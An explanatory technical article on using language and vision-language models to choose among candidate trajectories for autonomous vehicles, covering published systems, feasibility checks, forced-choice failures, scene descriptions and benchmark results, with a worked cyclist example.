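# Letting a language model choose an autonomous vehicle's trajectory: how the choice fails and how to check it

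## How a language model comes to choose a trajectory

An autonomous vehicle plans its movement a few seconds at a time and updates the plan as it drives. Each plan is a trajectory, a path that specifies where the vehicle will be at each moment. Some research systems generate several trajectories, called candidates, and use a language model to pick the one to drive. Others use a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input. The component that picks is called the selector, and the vehicle it picks for is the ego vehicle. Most of these systems have so far run only in simulators or on recorded drives.

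### Where the selector sits

*A Survey on Large Language Model-empowered Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides conventional driving software into four modules. Perception turns camera and lidar data into a description of the surroundings, including lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. Motion prediction estimates where moving vehicles and pedestrians will be over the next few seconds, often as several possible futures with a probability for each. Planning works at three scales: route planning picks the roads, behavioural planning decides what to do at important points along them, and trajectory planning computes the exact path and timing. Control then operates the steering, throttle and brakes to keep the vehicle as close to the trajectory as possible.

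The selector is part of planning. It chooses from existing candidate trajectories before control acts on one of them. Most of its information about the road comes from perception and prediction, and a text-only selector cannot account for a cyclist that perception missed.

Many newer systems blur these boundaries by training one large network to turn sensor data into a trajectory. One such design is the vision-language-action model (VLA), in which a VLM feeds a component that outputs trajectories or controls. A VLA often still chooses among candidate trajectories. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, list trajectory selection as one of four ways a VLA can produce an action. The other three are writing the action as text, computing its numerical values directly, and refining random noise step by step into a trajectory.

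### Why a language model, and why a list of options

The usual argument for using a language model starts from rare events. A planner that learns from driving data does well in situations the data contain, but new ones keep occurring on the road. *LanguageMPC* (Sha, Mu and colleagues, 2023) cites ChauffeurNet, an earlier planner that learned by imitation and could not learn an optimal policy even from 30 million examples. A language model is trained on text about much more than driving, so designers hope it can use common sense to handle situations missing from the driving data. One example in *LanguageMPC* is a left turn at a junction without lights, with an oncoming car going straight. Accelerating through may be physically possible, but the rule is to yield.

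A language model can also write out its reasons, whereas an ordinary neural planner gives engineers little to trace, but it is easy to overrate those written reasons. In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, Peng, He and colleagues (2026) had VLMs choose among numbered paths for a wheeled robot on sidewalks. At a junction, the model picked path 14, which followed the curve of the sidewalk and ended 3.2 m closer to the human operator's path than the planner's own choice did. On a routine straight stretch, the model gave nearly the same reasoning and picked 14 again, but this time the path ended 4.5 m farther from the operator's path than the planner's choice did. Someone reading only the two explanations would have had little chance of telling which choice was better.

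The most direct design has the model write the trajectory itself, as *GPT-Driver* (2023) did by recasting motion planning as a language-modelling problem. Other designers have the model choose from a list of options because of two difficulties with this approach. Language models are weak with precise numbers, so Sha and colleagues offer their model intervals of acceleration and steering instead of asking for values. A model that writes coordinates also accounts poorly for how a vehicle moves. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) cites several systems whose waypoints were infeasible, meaning the real vehicle could not drive them. With a list of options, a planner built for the task handles the geometry. The list also limits the model to a finite set of replies, so engineers can read the probability it gave to each one, as Doula, Mühlhäuser and Sanchez Guinea (2025) do in *SafePath*.

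Giving the model a list of trajectories stops it from inventing a bad one, but it can still pick a bad one from the list. Some authors claim more than this. Hu and colleagues write that selection ensures a trajectory within the vehicle's kinematic limits, which is true only if every candidate respects them. Peng and colleagues call any choice from their list "safe by construction" because the planner has already verified the candidates. But later in the paper they describe the planner as trained to avoid obstacles, which makes avoidance more likely but doesn't verify any particular trajectory. In their abstract, they also criticize planners whose top choice heads towards pedestrians.

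### LanguageMPC, an early selector

Sha and colleagues' 2023 system pairs GPT-3.5 with model predictive control (MPC). At every time step, an MPC controller computes the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost over a short horizon, then carries out only the first action.

A program first converts the scene into text that describes the road layout, the vehicles and their recent movements, and the traffic rules. It then draws three smooth curves from the ego vehicle along the centre lines of the three nearest lanes. (The source paper calls them Bessel curves, but its formula is the one for Bézier curves.) The curves don't account for traffic lights or other road users. The language model picks one as the reference trajectory for the controller to follow. The model also picks a likely path for each of the other vehicles, again out of three, and marks each vehicle 1 if it needs attention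 and 0 if it doesn't. The controller never receives the data of a vehicle marked 0, so a vehicle wrongly marked 0 is also left out of the safety calculation.

Next the model picks an interval for acceleration and steering, whose midpoint goes to the controller as a suggestion, and a set of weights from a fixed pool. The controller then minimises

$$C = C_{\text{track}} + C_{\text{act}} + C_{\text{safe}}$$

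The tracking cost grows with the distance from the reference trajectory and with differences in speed and heading. The action cost grows as acceleration and steering depart from the suggested values or change abruptly. The safety cost compares the distance to each remaining vehicle with a desired distance. In the left-turn example, the model picks a large weight for the action term, so "slow down and wait" takes priority over following the curve. The controller can therefore depart from the model's chosen trajectory whenever the other terms outweigh the tracking cost.

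The tests ran in the traffic simulator SUMO, on 25 difficult scenes for each of five kinds of situation. At junctions without signals, the same controller with fixed weights collided twice and failed to arrive within 200 seconds four times. With the language model, it never collided and failed to arrive in time once. In the scenes with a sudden obstacle, the controller collided in 3 of 25 with the language model and 8 of 25 without it, although the paper's discussion reports no collisions.

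The paper also reports results with parts of the system switched off, which are more informative about selection. Used on its own, the stage that contains the choice of path lowered the overall cost at unsignalised junctions from 235.6 to 218.5 and left the collisions at two. It made almost no difference at roundabouts. The suggested actions and the weights, without that stage, lowered the junction cost to 167.8 and the collisions to zero. The experiment is therefore fair evidence, in simulation and with an old model, that a language model can usefully set a controller's priorities, but weak evidence that it is good at picking trajectories.

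The model took about 2.5 seconds on average to answer, so it decides only every few seconds, and the controller runs on its own in between.

### Four ways to divide the work

Later systems split the labour between language model and planner differently, and authors use the word "selection" for several of these splits.

In the simplest arrangement, the model picks from a set of finished trajectories, as in the sidewalk robot of Peng and colleagues. The robot's planner generates 64 candidates, a program draws the 18 highest-scoring ones on the camera image as numbered coloured lines, and the VLM replies with a number or "stop". On about 2,000 snapshots of hard situations, the planner's top-scoring candidate was on average 1.64 m from the path a human operator had taken, while the closest available candidate was 0.39 m away. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the nine models compared, picked candidates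 that averaged 1.16 m away, closing about 38% of the gap. Three of the nine did worse than the planner. On about 3,000 routine snapshots, the VLM's picks were also worse than the planner's, which were already good.

A model can instead rank manoeuvres, such as "stay in the lane and brake", and a planner then turns the highest-ranked acceptable one into a trajectory, as in *SanDRA*. Language models handle words better than coordinates. But one manoeuvre covers many trajectories, from a gentle slowing to an emergency stop, and the model has not judged the particular one that the vehicle drives.

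A language model can also score the candidate trajectories instead of choosing one itself. In *MindDrive*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) use a VLM to assess every candidate on safety, comfort, efficiency and compliance with the rules. A small network combines these assessments into a single score, and the vehicle drives the candidate with the best score. The small network therefore determines how comfort is weighed against safety, and it can get that trade-off wrong even when each separate assessment is sound.

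The language model can instead propose trajectories and leave the choice to another component. In *AlpaSafe* (2026), a VLA generates eight candidates and a separate selector chooses among them. *Greedy Decoding Hides Good Plans* (2026) explains why several proposals are useful. A model that writes a trajectory piece by piece normally takes the most likely next piece each time. This may not produce the best trajectory, especially when the model has spread its probability over two different behaviours or over different timings of the same one. The method the paper tests samples extra trajectories from the unchanged model and ranks them with a small trained network. *SafePath* uses language models for both roles, with one writing the paths and another choosing among them.

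However the work is split, either the selection or the list of trajectories can fail. Sun and colleagues observe that a weak selector may pass over an excellent trajectory on the list, and that even a strong selector cannot choose well if the list has no good trajectories. The robot's 0.39 m and 1.16 m are an example of the first failure.

### What a selection prompt contains

Doula and colleagues give their selecting model a short prompt. It first assigns the model the role of a decision maker that chooses a path for an autonomous vehicle with a given goal. It then lists nearby objects with their coordinates and predicted positions. In their printed example, a car at (6.25, 6.21) is moving to (8.39, 5.22), a bicycle is moving to an unknown location, and three objects are labeled "pushable_pullable". Next, the prompt gives the ego vehicle's velocity, turning rate, acceleration, steering and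 four most recent positions, along with the goal, which in this example is to go right. It then presents the candidate paths, each with the reasons the generating model wrote for it. Finally, it instructs the model to answer with only one letter from A to E.

*Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) uses a different prompt, which shows the model six lettered candidates only after it has committed to a speed and a direction. Each candidate is a list of ten points. The response can include some explanation but must end with a line containing a single letter, which a program reads.

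Such a prompt leaves out most of the uncertainty about what the objects are, what they will do, and whether the model's answer is reliable. It lists "car" and "pushable_pullable" as facts, however uncertain the perception module's classifications were. In the example, it gives the car a single destination and the bicycle none, so the list has no natural place for a cyclist with two likely paths. The model's answer is a single letter, which doesn't show whether the model strongly preferred that option or found two options nearly equal.

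Each needs a different remedy. Better sensors and detectors reduce doubt about what is on the road. A cyclist may not have decided yet whether to cross, and no improvement to the selector will settle that, so the vehicle needs a trajectory that is tolerable whether or not the cyclist crosses. Confidence in the selector has to come from its record on cases where someone knows the right answer.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

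Researchers build that record in two ways. In an open-loop test, the system receives a recorded drive and proposes a trajectory at each moment, but its proposals don't affect the recording. The score is usually the distance to the human driver's path, or the share of trajectories that run into another road user's recorded position. Such tests are cheap and use real streets, but Doula and colleagues warn against relying heavily on the distance score. A trajectory can differ from the human's and be just as good, and earlier work that they cite found that a two-layer network could predict the human's path well from the vehicle's own past positions, with no information about the surroundings. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle drives the chosen trajectory, the scene changes in response, and the next decision starts from the vehicle's new position. Small errors can then build up into situations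 that no recording contains. However, in closed-loop simulation the other drivers are also programs, which may yield more or less readily than people would. The LanguageMPC collisions come from closed-loop simulation. The robot's distances to the human path are open-loop results, and it is not known whether a path 0.48 m closer to the operator's is also safer.

### A cyclist at the kerb

A constructed example, with invented numbers, gives the later calculations something definite to work on. The ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s. A cyclist is 20 m ahead and 4 m to the right, moving towards the lane at 2 m/s. Motion prediction gives a 60% chance that the cyclist crosses and a 40% chance that the cyclist stops at the kerb. An oncoming car is 60 m ahead, also travelling at 10 m/s. The selector receives four candidates:

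| Candidate | What the ego vehicle does |
|---|---|
| A | Keeps its speed |
| B | Brakes at 4 m/s² |
| C | Moves into the oncoming lane and stays there |
| D | Brakes at 12 m/s² |

The example treats the two cars and the bicycle as points, so their lengths and widths do not enter the arithmetic. It also assumes that perception is right about what is on the road.

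## Making the candidates: infeasible options and sets with no safe option

Planners usually build the list of candidates by sampling end states and connecting them with smooth curves, drawing on a fixed vocabulary of trajectories, sampling repeatedly from a generative model, or having a language model write the trajectories. None of these methods alone guarantees that the vehicle can drive every candidate.

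### What each method guarantees

A planner that samples end states picks a position, heading and speed a few seconds ahead and fits a curve to it from the vehicle's current state. A fifth-degree polynomial has six coefficients, enough to match position, speed and acceleration exactly at both ends, but the fit doesn't limit the motion in between. For a sideways move of $d$ metres in $T$ seconds that starts and ends with no sideways motion, the peak sideways acceleration is about $5.77\,d/T^2$. A 3.5 m lane change therefore takes 2.2 m/s² if it lasts three seconds and 9.0 m/s² if it lasts 1.5 seconds, which is more than ordinary tyres can supply. The planner has to compute the acceleration along each curve and discard those that exceed the limit. *DriveTTO* (2026) also searches over end states, but it completes each path using the shape of an existing proposal. The completed path may miss the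 requested end state, so the method stores each score under the state the path reached.

A fixed vocabulary is a set of trajectories that designers define in advance, so there is no curve to fit. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) describes how a scorer rates each trajectory for the current scene and the vehicle drives the one with the highest score. If the set comes from recorded drives, a real vehicle has already driven each trajectory or something close to it, but at the speed and on the road surface of that drive. A car travelling at 10 m/s cannot follow a trajectory that starts at 15 m/s. *Auto-JEPA* (2026), which retrieves candidate motions for each scene, has a learned filter for trajectories that leave the drivable area. The filter's inputs include the gap between the ego vehicle's speed and the candidate's starting speed.

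A stored trajectory may not fit the road even if the vehicle can follow it. *LAMP* (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in motion prediction, where the trajectories belong to other road users. The system learns 64 typical trajectories, and a network filters these down to the 16 that best match the lanes the road user can reach. On recorded traffic from the Argoverse 2 dataset, the final predictions scored 0.942 out of 1 for staying on the drivable area and 0.774 on a stricter measure that also covers lane connections and traffic rules. Without the filter, the scores were 0.898 and 0.713. Han and colleagues also note that low-probability trajectories are more likely to violate lane constraints. If the same holds for the ego vehicle's candidates, the alternatives on a selector's list are less reliable than the top one.

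A generative model can turn random noise into a trajectory, so each new sample of noise gives another candidate. Training on real drives makes drivable trajectories likely but doesn't guarantee them. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) calls the candidates in such a pipeline feasible, but the pipeline it describes has only a learned generator and a learned scorer, with no separate physical check. *FeasibleFlow* (2026) builds feasibility into generation by producing the trajectories together with a graded map of which vehicle positions and orientations will be feasible. That map is also learned, so it can be wrong. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) handles undrivable candidates through scoring. Each of its 64 candidates is a list of eight poses half a second apart, and the training scores are based on the motion that results from tracking the list, so an undrivable candidate is scored on what the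 vehicle would actually do.

A language model that writes trajectories offers the least assurance, because nothing makes its text fit the road or the vehicle. A drawing in *GAPL* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a car that must leave a three-lane highway by an exit on the right. One candidate from the model heads for an exit that doesn't exist and drifts out of the lane. Another makes an illegal lane change to the left. The third follows the instruction "Slowly turn right", which is too vague to control a car and could make it stall. The drawing illustrates these kinds of error but doesn't measure how often they occur.

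In Cui and colleagues' system, the language model (GPT-4.1-nano by default) proposes actions such as turning left or decelerating, and estimates each action's progress, crash risk, energy use and comfort. A network trained on simulator runs estimates the same quantities, and the system adjusts the language model's estimates towards the network's. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then chooses the action. They tested the system in four scenarios of Highway-env, a simple driving simulator. Collisions ended 2.2% of highway episodes and 5.2% of intersection episodes, compared with 3.1% and 5.8% for the best competing method. Removing the network's estimates raised the average displacement error by 3.05, compared with 1.74 for removing the language model's. The network's estimates therefore mattered more than the language model's, at least in a simulator that also supplied the training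 data.

### Checking candidate D

For the cyclist example, the feasibility check takes one line of arithmetic. Tyres can slow a car by at most the grip coefficient times gravity. With a grip of about 0.8, a reasonable figure for a dry road,

$$a_{\max} = \mu g \approx 0.8 \times 9.81 \approx 7.8\ \text{m/s}^2$$

Candidate D brakes at 12 m/s², which would need a grip of about 1.2, so the vehicle cannot drive it.

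D's waypoints don't show this. From 10 m/s, braking at 12 m/s² stops the car after $10^2/(2 \times 12) \approx 4.2$ m, which is 15.8 m short of the cyclist's line. B stops after 12.5 m, 7.5 m short. A selector that compares distances to the cyclist would therefore rank D safest. The real car needs at least 6.4 m to stop, even braking as hard as its tyres allow. It would still stop before reaching a cyclist 20 m away. But if a child stepped out 5 m ahead, D's waypoints would show the car stopping in time, while the real car would reach the child at about 4.6 m/s.

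A program can find the problem from the current speed and the first waypoint. D's first waypoint puts the car 3.5 m ahead after half a second. At a steady 10 m/s the car would cover 5 m in that time, so to fall 1.5 m short it would have to brake at $2 \times 1.5/0.5^2 = 12$ m/s².

Which trajectories are feasible depends on the grip estimate. On a wet road with a grip of 0.4, the limit falls to 3.9 m/s², and B, which brakes at 4 m/s², becomes infeasible too. Steering uses the same grip, so a trajectory that brakes and turns at once has less grip available for each.

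### When every option is bad

A rule that picks the highest-scoring candidate always returns one, however low the scores are, and so does a language model whose prompt requires a single letter. Suppose the list in the cyclist example contained only A and C. A reaches the cyclist's line after two seconds, at the same time as the cyclist, so it has a 60% chance of a collision. C puts the car head-on with the oncoming vehicle, and at a closing speed of 20 m/s they meet after three seconds. The model might give A 95% of its probability, but that would only mean that it rated A above C.

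*Auto-JEPA* contains a forced choice of this kind. It removes every candidate whose predicted probability of leaving the drivable area exceeds 0.2. If no candidates remain, it uses the unfiltered ranking, so the vehicle drives a trajectory that the filter rejected.

A "none of these" option gives the model an acceptable reply in such cases. It helps only if the model uses it at the right times and another component has a trajectory ready, because the reply doesn't include one. The planner can also add a braking candidate, computed from the current speed and grip, to every list. In the cyclist example, B is the braking candidate, and without it the model would have to choose between two likely collisions. But braking can be unsafe too, since a car close behind may not be able to stop, or the vehicle may halt on a railway crossing. A list with a braking candidate can therefore still lack a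 safe option, which is a reason to offer "none of these" as well.

Any step that shortens the list must also keep the braking candidate. *LUNA-AD* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to assign probabilities to twelve manoeuvres. Each combines a speed choice (accelerate, decelerate, cruise or stop) with a lane choice (keep the lane, change left or change right). The planner keeps every manoeuvre with a probability of at least 0.1, so the list is short when one manoeuvre clearly fits and longer when the scene is ambiguous. It then generates trajectories for each remaining manoeuvre and picks the trajectory with the highest combination of manoeuvre probability and a quality score for safety, comfort and traffic rules.

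The procedure has no rule that keeps "stop" among the candidates. The small model learns from ten sampled answers by a larger model, each weighted by a confidence score. If nine answers are to cruise, each with a confidence of 0.9, and one is to stop, with 0.8, stopping gets 0.8/8.9, or about 0.09. The driving system removes manoeuvres below 0.1, so stopping would be removed even if the small model reproduced these probabilities perfectly. On video from a campus drive, a version of the system that used larger models gave 0.901 to a slow left turn and 0.099 to stopping, which Yao and colleagues describe as a safety-oriented fallback. The same threshold would have removed it. If the model spread its probability evenly over all twelve manoeuvres, each would get about 0.083 and the list would be empty. The paper gives no rule for that case.

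Yao and colleagues ran closed-loop tests in nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded drives. In about 90% of runs on its hard test set and about 97% on its random set, the car avoided collisions, stayed on the road, drove in the correct direction and made progress. No other planner in the comparison had higher rates. The experiments that switched off parts of the system varied the model's training and memory but not the threshold, so they cannot show whether trimming the list helped or harmed.

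### Why extra samples may add little

A longer list helps only if its candidates fail in different scenes. If a generator produces a bad trajectory in 10% of scenes, six independent candidates would all be bad in about one scene in a million. But if half of the failures come from an error that every candidate shares, such as a missed cyclist, the whole list is bad in about 5% of scenes, however long it is.

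Ang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems*, measured this on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. They trained two planners that share a design but process the camera image differently, one with a VLM and the other with a vision-only network. The benchmark's score, which runs to 100, combines safety, progress and comfort. Taking the highest-scoring candidate in every scene shows what a perfect selector would achieve:

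| Candidates in each scene | Score with a perfect selector |
|---|---|
| 1 from the vision-only planner | 88.88 |
| 3 from the vision-only planner | 89.13 |
| 6 from the vision-only planner | 89.32 |
| 1 from the VLM planner | 90.80 |
| 3 from the VLM planner | 91.57 |
| 6 from the VLM planner | 91.95 |
| 1 from each planner | 93.58 |
| 6 from the two planners together | 94.00 |

Adding five extra samples from the VLM planner raised the score by 1.15 points, while adding a single trajectory from the weaker vision-only planner raised it by 2.78. Ang and colleagues attribute the small gains from extra samples to the limited diversity of samples from one model. The two planners also do well in different kinds of scenes. Among the scenes where their scores differed most, the VLM planner scored higher in all 12 with dense clutter or a blocked view, and the vision-only planner scored higher in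 55 of the 92 with simple lane keeping.

A trained scorer choosing between the two planners' trajectories achieved only about a third of the possible gain, scoring 91.75 against the VLM planner's 90.80 and the ceiling of 93.58. Adding nine blends of the two trajectories raised the score to 92.10. Each blend needs its own check, because if one trajectory passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, their average can hit it. The scorer was a small network, so a language model might do better or worse.

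Random variation around one plan has the same weakness. *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in a driving simulator. A language model chooses a manoeuvre, then the system generates randomly perturbed trajectories and evaluates them to find one to drive. If the manoeuvre is wrong, perturbing the trajectory is unlikely to fix it.

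### Filtering before or after the choice

Designers can remove bad candidates before the model sees the list, or they can check only the one it picks. *DiffVLA++* (2025) filters first. A perception model predicts the drivable area from the front camera, the system discards candidates outside it, and a weighted sum of predicted scores ranks the rest. If a language model were the selector, filtering first would remove D before its waypoints could lead the model to choose it. But the system has to check every candidate, and the filter's mistakes are hard to notice afterwards. If a shadow makes the predicted drivable area too small, the filter may delete the only trajectory around an obstacle, and the selector will choose from what is left.

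Checking only the chosen trajectory requires one check instead of perhaps 64. It also records how often the selector chooses an unacceptable trajectory, which early filtering would hide. But a rejection comes late. At LanguageMPC's 2.5 seconds per answer, a car at 10 m/s travels 25 m while it waits for a second answer, which takes it past the point where the cyclist crosses. If the model ranks the options, as in *SanDRA*, the system can move down the ranking instead of asking again.

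A system can do both, and the reason for rejecting a candidate suggests where the check belongs. Removing D early loses nothing if the grip estimate is right, because the car cannot drive it whatever the cyclist does. C is a bad choice here because of the oncoming car, but a filter that deleted every lane violation would also remove what may be the only way past a parked truck. Reachability filters, which compute where road users could be, can run at either stage. After early filtering, the system still needs to check the chosen trajectory, because the scene may have changed while the model was answering.

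## Describing the scene: when the model ignores where objects are going

A selector compares the candidates against the scene description it receives. Each candidate is a plan for the next few seconds, so the description has to cover where other road users will be then as well as where they are now. Many descriptions give present positions precisely but reduce future motion to a single point or omit it. Some models also answer much the same whether or not the prompt includes future motion.

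### Present and predicted positions

In the cyclist example, each position gives metres to the right of the ego vehicle's starting point, then metres ahead of it. The cyclist is at (4, 20). Candidate A puts the car at (0, 10), (0, 20) and (0, 30) after one, two and three seconds, so it passes 4 m from the cyclist's present position.

But a cyclist who crosses reaches (0, 20) at the same moment as the car. For two objects moving at constant velocity, the time and distance of their closest approach follow from their relative position $r$ and relative velocity $v$:

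$$t^* = -\frac{r \cdot v}{|v|^2}, \qquad d_{\min} = |r + t^* v|$$

For A and a crossing cyclist, $r = (4, 20)$ and $v = (-2, -10)$. This gives $t^* = 208/104 = 2$ s and $d_{\min} = 0$.

Candidate C meets the oncoming car after three seconds, but judged on present positions it looks even better than A. If the lanes are 3.5 m wide, C passes 7.5 m from where the cyclist is now, and after three seconds it is still 30 m short of where the oncoming car is now.

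The table relies on two further assumptions: a cyclist who stops is 2 m to the right of the ego vehicle's line, and C is fully in the other lane by the time it passes the cyclist.

| Candidate | Closest to the cyclist's present position | Closest if the cyclist crosses | Closest if the cyclist stops | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 m | 0 m, after 2 s | 2.0 m | 60% |
| B | 8.5 m | 7.6 m | 7.8 m | 0% |
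| C | 7.5 m | 3.4 m | 5.5 m | 100%, with the oncoming car after 3 s |

For a selector that used only present positions, B would have the most room. The selector might still choose A, because 4 m is a comfortable gap and A is the only one of the three candidates that keeps the car moving in its lane.

### What each kind of description leaves out

The most compact description is a list of coordinates. *GPT-Driver* gives each object one line with its type, current position and one predicted position, such as an adult at (−1.21, 6.78) "moving to (-1.29, 10.48)". *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) still uses this format. The line doesn't include the time of the predicted position, so the adult could be walking at 1.2 m/s if the prediction is for three seconds ahead, or running at 3.7 m/s if it is for one second ahead. The line also omits the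 prediction's probability and any alternative position.

A model can also misplace an object if it mistakes the order of the coordinates. *GPT-Driver* lists the sideways distance first, while the prompt in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* (2025) lists the forward distance first, with left as positive. A model that confused the two conventions would place the cyclist 4 m ahead and 20 m to the left.

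The *Robustness* prompt describes neighbouring vehicles in short phrases to a model that predicts where a vehicle will go. In its example, the ego vehicle travels at 78.52 km/h and a car 60 m behind in the left lane travels at 91.84 km/h. The model has to calculate that the car is gaining at 3.7 m/s and, at constant speeds, will draw level in about 16 seconds. The phrase gives only the neighbour's speed along the road, so it would be the same for a car drifting towards the ego vehicle's lane and one staying in its own.

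Descriptions in words alone lose more information. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Combating Partial Perception Deficit in Autonomous Driving with Multimodal LLM Commonsense*, built LLM-RCO, a system that takes over a simulated car when part of the camera view is missing. A VLM infers what the missing part may contain, describes it as an object with a motion, such as "Bicycle, oncoming at a constant speed", and then decides whether to keep moving or to stop and look. The phrase gives a direction but no distance, speed or time of arrival. A separate check for immediate hazards measures how much of the image the detected objects and missing regions fill, with a threshold of 5%, but ignores where the objects are going. With a 90-degree camera and a 4:3 image, a cyclist 20 m away would fill about 0.3% of the image, however fast the cyclist was approaching.

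A language model can also make mistakes when it describes the scene, before any trajectory is chosen. In *HCRMP*, Chen, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on five driving tasks and judged 57.95% of its outputs free of hallucination. The tasks covered scene understanding and responses in general, so the figure doesn't show how often the model misdescribes motion. In their system, a language model picks out the important road users and reduces their positions to direction categories, but a separate learned driving policy also receives the camera images.

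A single image doesn't show speed, so a cyclist waiting at the kerb can look nearly identical to one rolling towards it. Video contains the motion, but the model still has to extract it. In *Are Vision LLMs Road-Ready?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 10,000 multiple-choice questions about five-second driving clips, half of which showed crashes or near-crashes. No model scored above 40%. However, a model got credit for a question only if it chose the right answer every time the researchers reshuffled the options, and the questions covered many skills besides judging motion. The study tested only question answering, with models that are now more than a year old.

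An overhead drawing shows distances to scale, unlike a camera image, but it still needs several frames or arrows to show motion. In an image 500 pixels wide that covers 100 m, the cyclist moves only five pixels between frames half a second apart.

To build *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 camera images and overhead drawings from four moments, along with the position, speed and heading of each road user, and asked it which objects affected the ego vehicle. Human reviewers corrected 46% of the 3,189 scenes. Most often, they marked as irrelevant an object that the model had counted as a cause. The model misjudged which objects mattered even though it had the motion data, but the researchers note that their prompts may have contributed to the errors.

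### Three causes of the same mistake

If a selector picks A, the prompt may not have included a prediction that the cyclist would cross, the model may have ignored the prediction, or it may have used the prediction and miscalculated. Adding the prediction to the prompt fixes the first problem but not the second.

An engineer can separate the causes by running one scene several times. The stored prompt shows whether the model received the prediction. If it did, the engineer changes only the cyclist's predicted path, from crossing to stopping. The candidates stay in the same order because the list can also influence the answer. A working selector rejects A when the cyclist crosses and may accept it when the cyclist stops. If the model picks A both times, the engineer adds the correct closest distances to the prompt. If the model then switches to B, it probably had trouble with the arithmetic.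 If it still picks A, it isn't using the information.

### When the prediction is missing

In the selection prompt described earlier, a bicycle is moving to an unknown location. If such a prompt also omits the bicycle's speed, the text is the same for a cyclist waiting at (4, 20) and one riding towards the lane. Even a perfect reasoner could not tell the two scenes apart, so it would have to treat both with the same degree of caution.

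Perception often provides an estimate of the cyclist's speed even when prediction provides no destination, and the speed limits where the cyclist can go. At 2 m/s, the cyclist will be within 4 m of the present position after two seconds. A puts the car right at the edge of that 4 m circle, so describing the cyclist's future position as "somewhere within 4 m" would have been enough to raise a doubt about A.

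Describing only the most likely future does no harm in this example, because the cyclist is more likely to cross than to stop. If the cyclist instead had a 60% chance of stopping, the prompt would describe only a cyclist who stops at (2, 20), and A would appear to pass 2 m clear. The prompt would omit A's 40% chance of a collision. Averaging the two futures is no better, because with the original probabilities the mean predicted position after two seconds is 0.8 m to the right of the car's line, where the cyclist will not be in either case.

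Adding one line of text, such as "cyclist: 60% crosses, at (0, 20) after 2 s; 40% stops at (2, 20)", would avoid both problems. Doula and colleagues include something similar in a worked example for their path-generating model. They give coordinates for only one destination for the cyclist and mention in the reasoning that the cyclist could swerve, but give no probability for it.

*Let LiDAR Decide Where to Look* (2026) measures the effect of missing motion data on a different kind of planner, a network trained to plan from sensor data, with no language model choosing the trajectory. On recorded drives, removing the radar's velocity readings raised the share of planned trajectories that collided from 0.04% to 0.16%, and the average distance from the human driver's path from 0.520 m to 0.561 m. Both collision rates are so low that the fourfold rise may rest on few cases. The paper also reports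 that treating the moving objects selected by the planner as stationary put their positions off by 12.94 m after two seconds. The planner is designed to select fast objects, so the error for a cyclist would be smaller.

### When the model does not use it

*CausalDriveBench* has the most direct evidence of models failing to act on a change they have been told about. Chembu and colleagues tested ten driving VLAs and three general VLMs, each with about 8 billion parameters. Each model received a question, a navigation command, the ego vehicle's recent motion and camera images from four moments.

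The 7,285 questions distinguish objects that affect the ego vehicle now, objects that could affect it after one change (such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb), and objects that are irrelevant. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and random guessing would have scored 45.8%. The average score was 48.5% on objects that could become relevant, the category closest to a cyclist waiting at the kerb. Human annotators agreed least about this category, partly because they differed over what a pedestrian intended to do.

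In a further 1,000 driving cases, the prompt describes a change to the scene, such as a green light turning red, and the model writes a new trajectory. Among the eleven models with comparable figures, Orion's new trajectory was essentially the same as the original in 98.7% of cases, RecogDrive's in 89.0% and SimLingo's in 80.4%. The other eight models ranged from 17.5% to 46.7%. When trajectories did change, they often changed in the wrong way or by the wrong amount. WiseAD did best, making a clear change in the right direction in 48.7% of cases, followed by UniDrive-VLA at 20.1%.

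These results don't transfer directly to a selector that ignores a motion prediction. The cameras still showed the original scene, so a model that kept its trajectory may have relied on the images rather than the sentence that contradicted them. A real prediction about a cyclist doesn't contradict the images. The models also wrote trajectories instead of choosing from a list. A language model working with geometric checks produced the reference trajectories, so a different response could have been equally reasonable.

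Comparing the benchmark's two halves, the questions and the trajectories, is more useful to someone choosing a selector. Accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with trajectory error in the unaltered scenes (about −0.1). Cosmos-Reason-2 came first on the questions and fifth on the trajectories, while UniDrive-VLA came seventh on the questions and first on the trajectories. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but a model's ability to answer questions about a cyclist is a poor guide to how it will drive around one. In a test on a single scene, Chembu and colleagues also replaced the models' written reasoning with reasoning that called for contradictory behaviour. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory never changed, and neither did OpenREAD's when it had the images.

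Starting from a model already trained for driving may not help. In four comparisons between a driving model and a general model with the same base, the driving model always scored lower on the questions, by 2.3 to 33.7 percentage points.

In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) looked for the same weakness in still images. They asked six open VLMs, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, yes-or-no questions about 520 road scenes. At junctions, the models scored between 78% and 87% on questions about what was visible, but only between 52% and 71% on questions about what the driver should do.

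A separate set of junction questions covered where other road users were, what they would do next and what the ego vehicle should do. The models scored between 16.6% and 87.5% on what others would do, and between 51.1% and 62.3% on what the ego vehicle should do. Qwen2.5-VL's 87.5% is weaker evidence of skill than it appears, because across the whole set the model was right on 88.0% of the questions whose answer was "no" but only 51.3% of those whose answer was "yes". The published accuracies imply that about three-quarters of the correct answers were "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 75% on the set, higher than five of the six models did.

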